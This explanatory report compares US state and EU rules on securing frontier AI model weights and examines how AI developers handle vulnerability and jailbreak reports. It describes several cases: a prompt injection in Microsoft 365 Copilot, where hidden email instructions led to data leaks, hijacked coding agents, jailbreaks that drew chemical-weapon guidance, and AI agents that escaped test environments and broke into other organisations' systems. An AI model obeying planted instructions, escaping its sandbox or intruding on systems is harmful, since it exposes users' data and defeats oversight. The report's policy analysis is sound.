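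Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of AI developers. Its governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). From January 1, 2028, the act requires annual audits of developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that California and New York have similar laws but don't require audits.

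An audit's scope is the set of claims the auditor will check. In Illinois, the scope is the act's entire section on safety frameworks. A framework must cover ten topics, including the security of unreleased weights. The company must describe its practices and follow that description, but the act sets no minimum level of protection. Vague promises are hard to break, so the audit duty gives companies a reason to write vaguely unless the law also specifies what a framework must say about security.

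The auditor then gathers evidence, usually from a sample. To check a rule that two employees must approve every release of an encryption key, an auditor might pick 60 releases at random from the past year. If 5% of all releases broke the rule, the chance that the sample would include none of them is 0.95^60, or just under 5%. If only one release in a thousand broke the rule, the auditor would miss the problem about 94% of the time. Sampling is therefore good at finding frequent violations but can easily miss a rare one, which may be all a thief needs. For model weights, it would be better to compare the full register of copies with the storage systems, as far as software allows, and to hire people to attempt a break-in.

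SB 315 requires neither. It leaves the method to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which is weak guidance because, as Mitch and colleagues note, security standards in the field remain underdeveloped. Auditors can see all the material they reasonably need. The company may make them read it on its premises and forbid them to copy it or take notes. These limits protect secrets but make it hard for anyone to recheck the auditor's work.

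The company chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, though the act doesn't define "financial interest", and the payment can't depend on the result. An auditor who hopes to be rehired still has a reason to be lenient. The auditor must be competent, but the only technical expertise the act mentions is in the safety of frontier models, and an expert in that may not know how to test the security of a data centre.

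The report must state whether the company has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. It also lists the people involved and their conflicts of interest. Its explanation of the method may be the most useful part for outsiders, because it should show whether the auditor inspected servers or only read policies. The company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

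A company that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The first audits may also cover little, because the duties to have a framework and to audit it begin on the same day.

### RAND's four models

Mitch and colleagues drew on security rules in US industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care to outline four ways of overseeing AI developers. The models differ in who does the checking and in what a passed check would mean:

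| Model | Who checks | What the check would verify |
|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A new institute in the Commerce Department, with government penetration testers | That developers of high-risk models follow an approved security plan and can withstand staged attacks |
| Authorisation for federal use | An accredited assessor chosen by the developer, then a federal office | That a supplier's controls match the sensitivity of the government data its model handles |
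| Industry certification | An outside auditor, then a committee of an industry consortium | That a member meets standards that the industry helped to write |
| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody across the whole industry | Only what each company chooses to have tested |

Under the first model, developers would face the strictest checks on AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Inspectors would compare the security plan with actual practice, and testers from agencies such as the National Security Agency could try to break in. The institute could halt training after serious or repeated violations. Developers of the least powerful AI models would certify themselves, although self-certification has a poor record in health care and defence.

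The second model would cover only companies that sell to the government. Its top tier, for secret data, would require the equivalent of SL5, which RAND had judged not yet possible in its earlier study in 2024. Unless that has changed, no developer could qualify for that tier.

The consortium in the third model would have to name members that failed, which might discourage companies from joining. The US electricity industry tried voluntary standards for years, but some companies didn't fully follow them, and Congress made the standards enforceable in 2005.

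RAND rates the first model highest for security and likely compliance, but also as the most burdensome for industry. These ratings are judgements, because RAND had too little data on how secure the regulated companies were to say which approach works best. It also interviewed few current employees of AI companies.

Like the first model, SB 315 binds every large developer, but each developer writes its own standard and no government tester tries to break in. Some would consider that enough for now. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

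### The objection that audits reward paperwork

A security expert told Mitch and colleagues that organisations under rigid rules may assume that complying makes them secure. In the payment card industry, companies have to pass automated scans, but researchers found that some scanning tools missed known vulnerabilities, so companies with serious unfixed weaknesses sometimes got certificates. Customers who rely on such a certificate may be worse off than if there were none.

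But the defence contractors that lacked multi-factor login had neglected a basic protection while vouching for their own security, and even a simple checklist audit could find that. Paperwork had not distracted them from real security. The card industry's problem was a poor test, which is a reason to use better ones. An auditor could test an AI developer's security as well as review its documents, for example by having someone try to move a harmless dummy file out of the weight storage and timing the response.

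Tests like this need skilled people, and regulators often have too few. HIPAA covers more than a million organisations, yet the number of federal investigators fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, and at one point there were only 60. There are far fewer frontier AI companies, so even a small office could inspect each of them every year if it could hire people who know how to break into a well-defended network.

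## Laws that make AI developers publish security information

An auditor in Illinois will compare what a company does with the framework it has published. The rules for writing that framework, most of which Illinois took from California, therefore limit what an audit can find.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It places heavier duties on large frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A small laboratory that belongs to a very large company therefore counts as large.

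A large developer has to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten topics. The seventh is how it protects "unreleased model weights" against anyone, inside or outside the company, who might alter or transfer them without permission. The act contains no other instructions for this part of the framework. A smaller frontier developer only has to publish a short report with each new model. The report covers details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, and doesn't have to mention security.

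The word "approaches" means that a developer must describe its security but doesn't have to meet a set level of protection. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". A company that truthfully described weak security would arguably have complied.

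The act doesn't define "unreleased". A model that customers use through a website is on the market, but its weights have never left the company. These weights should count as unreleased, because otherwise the duty would end when the public started using the model. The act usefully refers to internal parties, so a company can't write only about outside hackers. But the company doesn't have to specify which insiders it can stop, and it can leave out user data, source code and know-how.

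A developer may redact its framework to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. This partly solves a problem raised in Swire's work, where a reader can't tell whether a company is hiding something from thieves or from competitors. But no official has to approve a redaction. California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of some risk assessments, but the act doesn't require developers to send it the unredacted framework, so the stored copy would matter mainly if the state sued.

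Two rules deal with false statements. Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a biological weapon attack. The definition includes risks from storing a model, so a false claim about how a company guards its weights could well fall under the first rule.

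Neither rule applies to a statement that the company made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a developer states that it encrypts every copy of its weights, and someone then finds two unencrypted copies that it had forgotten. If the developer kept a careful register of copies and relied on it, the exception would probably protect it. A developer that had never made a register would struggle to show that its claim was reasonable.

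The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The penalty applies only to large developers and covers a missing or inadequate framework, a false statement, an unreported incident, and a failure to follow the framework. A smaller frontier developer that misled the public would violate the act but face no fine under it.

According to the committee, legislators narrowed the bill to address its opponents' concerns. They cut the maximum fine from $10 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have begun in 2030, and added the good-faith exception.

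Without audits, California depends heavily on employees to find out whether a framework is accurate. The act protects staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the attorney general. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, notes that general labour law also protects other California employees who report a breach of the statute. Legislators removed contractors from the bill's own whistleblower protections, although contractors may see failures that permanent staff don't.

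### New York, Illinois and Connecticut

Three other states use the same thresholds of computing power and revenue, but their duties differ:

| | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 | Connecticut: Public Act 26-15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Required text on security** | California's topics, described "in detail" | California's wording | None |
| **Who reads it** | The public; a new state office can ask for more | The public; an auditor sees the full text | Nobody outside, as there is nothing to publish |
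| **What the company may withhold** | Same grounds as California | Same grounds, but not from the auditor | Not applicable |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1,000 per violation |
| **Start of these duties** | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 | October 1, 2026 |

New York's RAISE Act originally went further than SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, praised the bill in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) for requiring reasonable cybersecurity protections and barring the release of models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. The governor signed it on December 19, 2025, after negotiating an amendment with legislators. That amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, became law on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's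 *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It repealed the original article and replaced it with one modelled on SB 53, which requires developers to describe their security but doesn't require that security to be reasonable.

Lawyers and policy researchers disagree about how much the remaining differences between the New York and California laws matter. A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic. Kodama and Chen take this to require more detail than California does. In *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, Morrison Foerster treats the two states' frameworks as identical. The ten topics match, but a developer that reused a vague paragraph from its California framework would be taking a risk in New York.

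Unlike California, New York also has a new office, within its Department of Financial Services, that can make rules to implement the act. The office may consider requiring companies to publish more or to send it their frameworks, and it could define "in detail" without new legislation. Large developers pay the office's running costs and must file a statement of their ownership and contacts, with a penalty of $1,000 for each day they fail to file.

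In Illinois, developers must file a similar statement starting in January 2027, a year before they need a framework. They could also comply with the whole Illinois act by meeting a future federal standard that the state has designated, but only if that standard included audits at least roughly as strict as those in Illinois. California and New York allow this substitution only for incident reports.

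The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) is a whistleblower law. It requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel by January 1, 2027, for certain employees to report catastrophic dangers. Directors and officers see the reports at least quarterly, unless a report accuses them. A security engineer could use the channel to warn that a model's weights are badly protected, but the channel would give the public no information.

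Davis Polk's *Connecticut’s AI legislation* (2026) contrasts this act with California's, which it describes as offering a private right of action. Employees who suffer retaliation do have that right in California, but customers and researchers can't sue over a misleading framework.

### The European Union

The EU requires developers to secure their models as well as describe how they do so. Article 55 of the AI Act obliges providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes such a risk when training a model takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and it has no revenue test.

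A provider can follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that it complies. Kodama and Chen list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of its security chapter, while Meta declined to sign. A company that doesn't sign has to prove its compliance another way, for instance by comparing its measures with the code's. It can also expect more requests for information, because the EU's AI Office will know less about how it works.

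A signatory's Security Goal must cover insiders, non-state outsiders, and any other attackers the company expects, given its models' current and likely future capabilities. The signatory must then adopt measures that meet the goal.

This minimum may be demanding. Anthropic's Security Goal may differ from ASL-3, which excludes sophisticated insiders. If it has the same exclusion, the AI Office would have to decide whether a company can promise protection against insiders in general while excluding those with the most access.

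A company that signs the European Commission's code explains its security goal and measures in a Model Report, which it sends to the AI Office by the time the model goes on sale. The company may redact the AI Office's version only where national security law requires it, and the AI Office must keep the contents confidential. Officials therefore get a nearly complete account of how the company protects its weights, which no US state law guarantees.

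The public gets much less. A signatory must publish summaries of its framework and Model Reports only if, and as far as, necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. It may remove anything that would weaken its protections or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary of a Model Report includes a high-level description of the security measures, which could be as short as a paragraph. California instead makes publication the default, requiring a company to publish its framework except for redactions it can justify.

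The code's security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than at least one whose weights anyone can download. A thief would gain little by stealing a model worse than one available for free. But stolen weights may still reveal a company's know-how, and a model can be worse overall but better at one dangerous task, such as designing a pathogen. The exemption also covers more models with each release of a strong open-weight model. SB 53 has no such exemption, so a large developer must describe how it protects any unreleased frontier weights, even if better ones are free.

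Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. How well it can use this power depends partly on its staff. When the chairs of the drafting groups presented the security chapter in July 2025, they backed a proposal to enlarge the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and called for much higher pay for technical experts.

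### How close these documents come to a white paper

None of these laws uses the term "security white paper". Their requirements match its parts unevenly:

| Part of a white paper | California, New York and Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| **Assets** | Unreleased weights | Weights and the systems that hold them |
| **Attackers** | "Internal or external parties", with no need to be more specific | Classes of attacker that the company must specify |
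| **Controls** | Whatever the company chooses to describe | Appendix 4 measures or justified substitutes |
| **Outside checks** | A description of how the company uses third parties; an audit in Illinois | Independent security reviews |
| **Known gaps** | Not required | No separate list, but an explanation of how the measures meet the goal |
| **Changes** | New version and reasons within 30 days of a material change | Changelog with version numbers and dates |

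The EU Model Report is close to a white paper in content, but it isn't public. Companies do publish the American frameworks, though they can comply with one that mostly lists topics.

The companies' existing safety policies show how much latitude the American wording allows. Google DeepMind's framework only recommends RAND security levels, so an attorney general could hardly accuse the company of misstating its security. Meta's framework commits the company only to measures that are feasible and commercially practicable. To prove a breach, the state would have to show that a measure Meta had rejected was practicable, and Meta would hold most of the evidence. Both documents predate SB 53's entry into force, but the act would not have required firmer wording on security.

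Anthropic is more specific, but the document SB 53 requires a company to follow is its framework. If one of Anthropic's ten controls on model weights appears only in its risk report and not in its Frontier Compliance Framework, the company could drop that control without breaking this requirement. It still couldn't falsely claim to have the control, because the ban on misleading statements applies wherever a company makes them. An enforceable white paper duty would therefore have to specify which document is binding, or companies could put the details in one they don't have to follow.

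Anthropic redacted caveats on six of ten controls without naming the six, which raises a similar issue. SB 53's rule for frameworks requires a company to describe the character of what it removed, unless the description would itself do harm. Anthropic could reasonably argue that naming the six would direct attackers to the weakest controls, but without the names the public can't fully rely on any of the ten.

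### Enforcement and alleged breaches

The new duties in New York and Illinois have yet to begin, so SB 53 and the EU rules have had the first tests.

In February 2026, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI treated as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said the release lacked safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging work. OpenAI denied any violation. It argued that the framework required those safeguards only when a model had both high cybersecurity risk and the ability to act independently over long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

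The dispute was about safeguards on a model's behaviour, but a similar one could arise over a promise about weights. The company writes the rule and interprets it first, so ambiguity tends to help the company. The Midas Project couldn't take the matter to court itself, because only the attorney general can seek the penalty.

The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026, Reuters reported on December 4, citing Bloomberg. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. The measures in Appendix 4 include isolating models, so the cases could show how strictly the Commission interprets the code. The cases may also fail on the preliminary question of whether the AI Act applies. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers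 this kind of testing.

### Bills in Congress

A federal law could replace much of this. SB 53 provides that it doesn't apply to the extent that federal law preempts (overrides) it. Congress hasn't passed such a law.

As of December 4, 2026, members of Congress had proposed three major AI bills, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could presumably see security arrangements that no published framework describes.

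None of the three would override stronger state laws. Duties such as the Illinois audit would probably survive, while a weaker state rule might not. Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which would override some state laws. After Politico published the draft in October, the company said the override wording was not precise enough and that it would rewrite it, according to The Next Web.

### Whether a duty to publish is enough

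Supporters of these laws argue that legislators don't yet know enough to prescribe security measures. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, explains that writing rules too early may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting too long may leave the public exposed. SB 53 addresses this by requiring companies to produce evidence that legislators can use in later laws. The argument has some force for weight security, because RAND's experts disagreed about what the higher security levels should contain, and a legislature that fixed a list of controls in 2025 might have chosen badly.

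Before 2026, a company in California could abandon a voluntary safety policy and face little more than criticism. Under SB 53, a large developer that departs from its published framework now risks a fine, and AEI counts this power to enforce commitments among the benefits of mandated transparency. Singer and colleagues nevertheless call SB 53 a first step, and want California to get better at verifying what companies write. In their view, the state also still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be.

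Critics reply that a company can set its own obligations low. If it promises that two employees will approve every release of an encryption key, a single lapse may cost it up to $1 million, whereas a promise of "robust access controls" risks almost no penalty. A company can also lower its obligations later, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days, and the act doesn't require the justification to be a good one.

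SB 53 has no easy way to correct this. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the act every year, but its recommendations cover who counts as a frontier developer, not what a framework must contain. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants federal agencies to have the power to set formal standards, including minimum safety measures, and enforce them.

The critics are right that the state laws now require little more than a truthful statement of intent about one asset. Their remedy may be more than the problem needs, at least at first. A regulator could require companies to disclose which attackers they aim to stop, whether they have a complete register of copies, when outsiders last tested their defences and which of the problems found remain unfixed, all without settling which controls work best. SB 53's findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting",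 yet each company chooses its own format. New York's office could start to change that by rule from January 2027, and it could sensibly begin with the Security Goal, which already requires companies to specify their attackers.

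## How an AI developer receives and resolves a vulnerability report

Outsiders who find a way past the defences described in a developer's security white paper need a way to report it. ISO/IEC 29147 requires a vulnerability disclosure policy to include little more than a working contact, but a report that reaches the developer can still fail at any later stage.

### From first contact to publication

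Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) covers all of these stages in a few pages, which makes it a convenient example.

A researcher first has to find out where to send the report. Many companies put a file named security.txt in a standard place on their websites. Anthropic's file links to a reporting form and to the policy. The file expires on December 31, 2026, and whoever renews it can check the links then. If a company lists no contact, a report may get through only if the researcher knows somebody there. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) recall having to ask personal contacts to get their findings to the right team. Few other researchers have as many contacts as Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers.

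The next thing to check is the scope, meaning the systems and kinds of flaw the company wants to hear about. Anthropic accepts reports on the websites, apps and other internet-facing systems that it controls. It excludes physical break-ins, deception of its staff and attacks that overload a server. It also excludes systems that suppliers run, even under Anthropic's domain name. The incidents Anthropic reported in July 2026 involved a misconfigured test environment at an outside company, so a researcher who had noticed the mistake would have had to report it under that company's policy, if it had one. Without a stated scope, researchers can't tell which tests the company allows, and the company can later reject any report as unwanted.

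Adversarial testing of Anthropic's models is also out of scope, but the company welcomes jailbreak reports by email. The policy and the company's bug bounty terms of May 2026 give different addresses for these reports.

Rules for testing limit what researchers may do on the systems in scope. Under Anthropic's rules, researchers may exploit a flaw only as far as needed to prove it exists. They may not break into other people's accounts or keep any data they collect. Someone who found a way to read customers' conversations could demonstrate it on a second account of their own, and would have to report any stranger's data they saw by accident. If a company has no such rules, careless testers may harm its customers, and even careful testers have no rules to cite in their defense if someone accuses them of hacking.

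In return, Anthropic offers a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who research and report vulnerabilities in good faith under the policy. Anthropic alone decides who has done so. It makes no promise about their accounts, which it could presumably still close. The safe harbour also may not protect people who jailbreak the models, because the policy doesn't cover that kind of testing. OpenAI's terms were broader on this point in 2024, when it extended its safe harbour to research on model issues that followed its policy. A researcher without any safe harbour has good reason to stay silent or publish anonymously.

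Anthropic commits to acknowledging a report within three business days, compared with the five that RFPolicy required in 2000. OpenAI's CVE assignment policy of November 2025 sets the same three-day target. Until a company replies, the reporter can't know whether anyone has read the message. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, with redacted evidence that the company's model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automatic reply. Under RFPolicy, a week of silence would have freed the reporter to publish. The threat of publication works badly in this case, because publishing the method could have helped someone build the weapon.

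The company then triages the report, checking it and passing it to someone who can fix the flaw. A company that triages badly may start with the report that has the most alarming title instead of the one that describes the most serious flaw. Anthropic's bounty terms require a working demonstration and pay only the first person to report a given flaw. They also warn researchers about a group of flaws in Claude Code, its programming tool, that let commands run without the user's permission. Anthropic is working on a general fix for these flaws and will probably close new reports of them as duplicates, so the warning saves time for both researchers and the company.

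Companies usually judge severity themselves, and others may disagree with them. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, an alleged jailbreak led the US government to shut off access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch. After a review with the government and partners such as Amazon, Anthropic reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, including models from OpenAI and the Chinese developer Moonshot. Whether a jailbreak is severe therefore depends partly on what attackers can already get elsewhere, which a single reporter can rarely establish. (Shared severity scales, which might settle such disputes, come up in the next section.)

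AI developers run most of their products on their own servers, so one change can protect every user at once, whereas curl's users each had to install the new version. Anthropic promises to take "appropriate steps" as far as feasible but sets no deadline. A company that takes reports and doesn't act on them mainly increases the number of people who know about the flaw.

The last steps are credit and publication. Anthropic will name the reporter, with permission, in any public notice, but it doesn't promise to issue one. Researchers build careers on such credit, and those who expect none have a reason to publish without waiting for the company. Anthropic's policy forbids publication until the company has given written notice. The company says it supports researchers' right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing, but the policy sets no date after which they can publish without that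 notice. Anthropic sets deadlines for other companies to fix the flaws it reports to them, and a law could hold developers to the deadlines they set for others.

### A flaw in Microsoft's Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can read a worker's email and files. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security told Microsoft that Copilot was vulnerable to prompt injection. An outsider could send an email containing hidden instructions, and Copilot might later follow them and leak the recipient's data, even if the recipient never clicked on anything. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it on its own servers in May. On June 11, Microsoft published an advisory, CVE-2025-32711, and Aim Security published its research. Microsoft said it knew of no affected customers and users didn't need to install anything.

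The fix took longer than the 90 days that Project Zero would have allowed, but nobody broke the embargo. Microsoft could wait several weeks between the fix and the advisory because no vulnerable copies remained. The advisory was still useful to customers, who could learn from it that their data had been at risk for months and decide whether to look for signs of theft.

Under its CVE policy, OpenAI generally does not reserve CVE numbers for flaws on its own servers, so a similar flaw in ChatGPT would probably never appear in the CVE catalogue.

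Companies have also skipped the last step for tools that customers set up themselves. ThreatCluster, a security news aggregator, describes how researchers hijacked AI agents from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft's GitHub. All three agents work with GitHub Actions, a service that automates tasks for software projects, and attackers could have used them to steal access keys. Anthropic raised the flaw's severity score from 9.3 to 9.4, paid $100 and updated a section of its documentation. Google paid $1,337, and GitHub paid $500 after first replying that it couldn't reproduce the problem. None of the three assigned a CVE number or published an advisory, so a team that had installed one of the agents could have checked the CVE catalogue and found no record of the flaw.

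Anthropic probably paid so little for such a severe flaw because its bounty terms set a $100 reward for reports that lead to a warning in the documentation. Under that rule, the reward depends on how the company responds to the flaw, regardless of how dangerous it is.

### What 264 vendors publish

Microsoft and Anthropic have unusually detailed policies. To see what the rest of the industry does, Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, identified 264 distinct vendors in nine AI product lists from the market research firm Gartner. They looked for each vendor's policy in security.txt files, on bounty platforms, through search engines and on the vendor's website.

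Piao and colleagues found no way to report a vulnerability at 96 of the vendors they studied, or 36%. Another 40% ran a bug bounty, and 16% had a disclosure policy but offered no payment. The remaining 21 vendors gave only an email address or similar contact. Forty-eight vendors, or 18%, mentioned AI risks in their policies. The study appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026 with the same headline figures.

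A law for frontier developers would cover few of these companies. Many of them sell data science platforms, and 68% of that group had no channel. Among companies that provide models, the figure was 8%. For these companies, the more common problem is a channel that won't accept the flaw in question. The study counted how often policies explicitly accepted or excluded each type:

| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
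|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements by the model) | 1 | 6 |

Vendors accept reports of flaws that expose data or their own intellectual property and are much less willing to accept reports of bad answers, although the numbers behind this pattern are small. Eight vendors gave lack of demonstrable impact as a reason for an exclusion, seven said the model was behaving as expected, and five said nobody could reproduce the flaws reliably.

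Policies that mentioned AI were also more complete. Two thirds of them had a safe harbour, compared with 18% of the others, and 65% stated how quickly the company would respond, compared with 31%. Mentioning AI probably didn't cause the difference, since a company with a large security team is likely to write a longer policy on every subject. Based on the safe harbour figures, roughly a fifth of all 264 vendors offered one.

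Piao and colleagues studied companies' written policies, which may differ from how the companies treat people who report vulnerabilities. The study's record of policy changes ends in August 2025, before the largest developers opened several of their current reporting channels.

### Where to send a report at the largest developers

Anthropic and OpenAI now divide reports among several channels by type of harm. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a Safety Bug Bounty for dangers that don't count as security vulnerabilities. It covers attacks in which planted text hijacks a user's AI agent, if they work at least half the time, but excludes jailbreaks. In July, OpenAI turned a temporary programme for biological jailbreaks into a permanent private one and doubled the top reward to $50,000.

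Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* gives accepted participants free access to a test version of the latest model and a set of harmful biological questions. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new jailbreak that gets detailed answers to them. People outside the programme can submit reports through the form on Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page. When Anthropic restored access to Fable 5, it also announced a programme for jailbreaks that get hacking help from that model.

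| Channel | Who can use it | What it covers | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: disclosure policy and bug bounty | Anyone who follows the rules | Flaws in systems and code | No publication before written notice |
| Anthropic: public form | Anyone | Universal jailbreaks for biological threats | None mentioned |
| Anthropic: cyber jailbreak programme | Anyone | Hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5 | No agreement, but coordinated timing |
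| Anthropic: Model Safety Bug Bounty | Accepted applicants | Universal jailbreaks for biological threats | Agreement that covers even fixed flaws |
| OpenAI: security reports and bounty | Anyone who follows the rules | Flaws in systems and software | Secret until fixed, then coordinated timing |
| OpenAI: Safety Bug Bounty | Public programme | Agent hijacking and other misuse, without jailbreaks | None mentioned at launch |
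| OpenAI: Bio Bounty | Accepted applicants | Universal jailbreaks for biological threats | Agreement required |

Bug bounties still pay the most for conventional security flaws. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reported in November that exceptional critical findings could now earn $172,000, more than three times the reward for a biological jailbreak. Piao and colleagues found that, of the 33 bounties with public prices for AI flaws, nine paid more for them than for most other flaws of similar severity, but none paid more than its top reward for a conventional flaw.

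Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Google says it does so because fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it relies instead on reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave counter that some defences can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. When they tried Google's tools, they found a "thumbs-down" button that brought no acknowledgement and a legal form that did not guarantee action. Neither had a place to describe how a jailbreak worked.

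Google's reason is fair grounds for refusing to promise a fix by a certain date, but it doesn't explain why the company can't accept a detailed report and confirm receipt. Piao and colleagues note that Google has also argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. This is true when someone tricks a chatbot into swearing, but it is a poor argument when the chatbot helps someone with a weapon, because the victims would be other people.

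Even so, Piao and colleagues place Google and Meta among the nine vendors that do most to support AI vulnerability reports. They credit companies for clearly defining which AI flaws they accept reports about, which a company can do while still refusing reports of jailbreaks.

Anthropic already had a public reporting form that anyone could use in January 2026, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave overstate their case when they write that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere to report a biological jailbreak safely to a developer. But the page with the form promises neither a reply nor legal protection, so their complaint about safety is stronger than their complaint about access.

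The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit whose panels of outside experts have graded AI developers since 2024, also examined disclosure and bug bounties for its Summer 2026 Safety Index. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that its risk assessment grades were C+ for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, D+ for Meta and D- for SpaceXAI. A C+ indicates, among other things, "little external input". Google got the same grade as Anthropic even though Google has no comparable channel for jailbreaks, so the grade can't depend much on reporting channels.

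### Confidentiality agreements

The agreements for the two biological programmes go well beyond an embargo. Anthropic's participants may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they may not describe a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after the company has fixed it. Under the terms of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, the agreement covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

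There is a good argument for some of this secrecy. A prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a pathogen might work on another company's model, and the answer stays dangerous after the first company fixes the flaw. But the agreements also cover facts that would not help an attacker, such as how many universal jailbreaks participants found and how long the company took to block them. Legislators need those figures to judge whether safeguards work.

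Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that the agreements also don't clearly allow a participant to warn a second company whose model has the same weakness, which could leave other developers exposed. By contrast, Anthropic promises in its ordinary disclosure policy never to restrict reports to other organisations. Its cyber jailbreak programme also lets researchers tell other affected developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute that openness to outside pressure, because Anthropic set up the programme after the government had intervened over Fable 5.

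They propose that agreements should cover full prompts and harmful outputs, and that researchers should be free to describe their work in general terms once the vulnerability is fixed or a set period has passed. Researchers could also notify governments and other affected developers at any time. This division seems sensible, and a legislature could adopt it without requiring any company to run a bounty. But companies might invite fewer people to test their models if they couldn't control what the testers said afterwards.

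### What US law protects

A company's safe harbour binds only that company, and US law adds little protection. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, penalises unauthorised access to computers. Since 2022, the Justice Department's charging policy has been that federal prosecutors "should decline prosecution" for good-faith security research. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), by disclose.io, a project that promotes safe harbours, quotes the policy's statement that it creates no right anyone can enforce in court. The department could withdraw the policy, which doesn't stop state prosecutors from bringing charges or companies from suing.

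The policy may also leave out much of the research on AI models. Ilona Cohen, the chief legal officer of the bounty platform HackerOne, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that it "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research." Someone who gets a chatbot to reveal another user's data has plainly found a security flaw, but testing whether the chatbot gives worse advice to women may not count as security research.

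The Digital Millennium Copyright Act poses a separate risk because it forbids breaking the technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. An exemption allows this for good-faith security research, but it expressly provides no defence under other laws, including the hacking statute. The exemption comes up for renewal every three years, and the Copyright Office took comments on the next renewal until September 28, 2026.

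Neither protection stops a developer from closing a tester's account. Someone who tests a chatbot by typing in prompts is probably more likely to lose their account than to be prosecuted, because looking for harmful answers usually breaks the terms of service.

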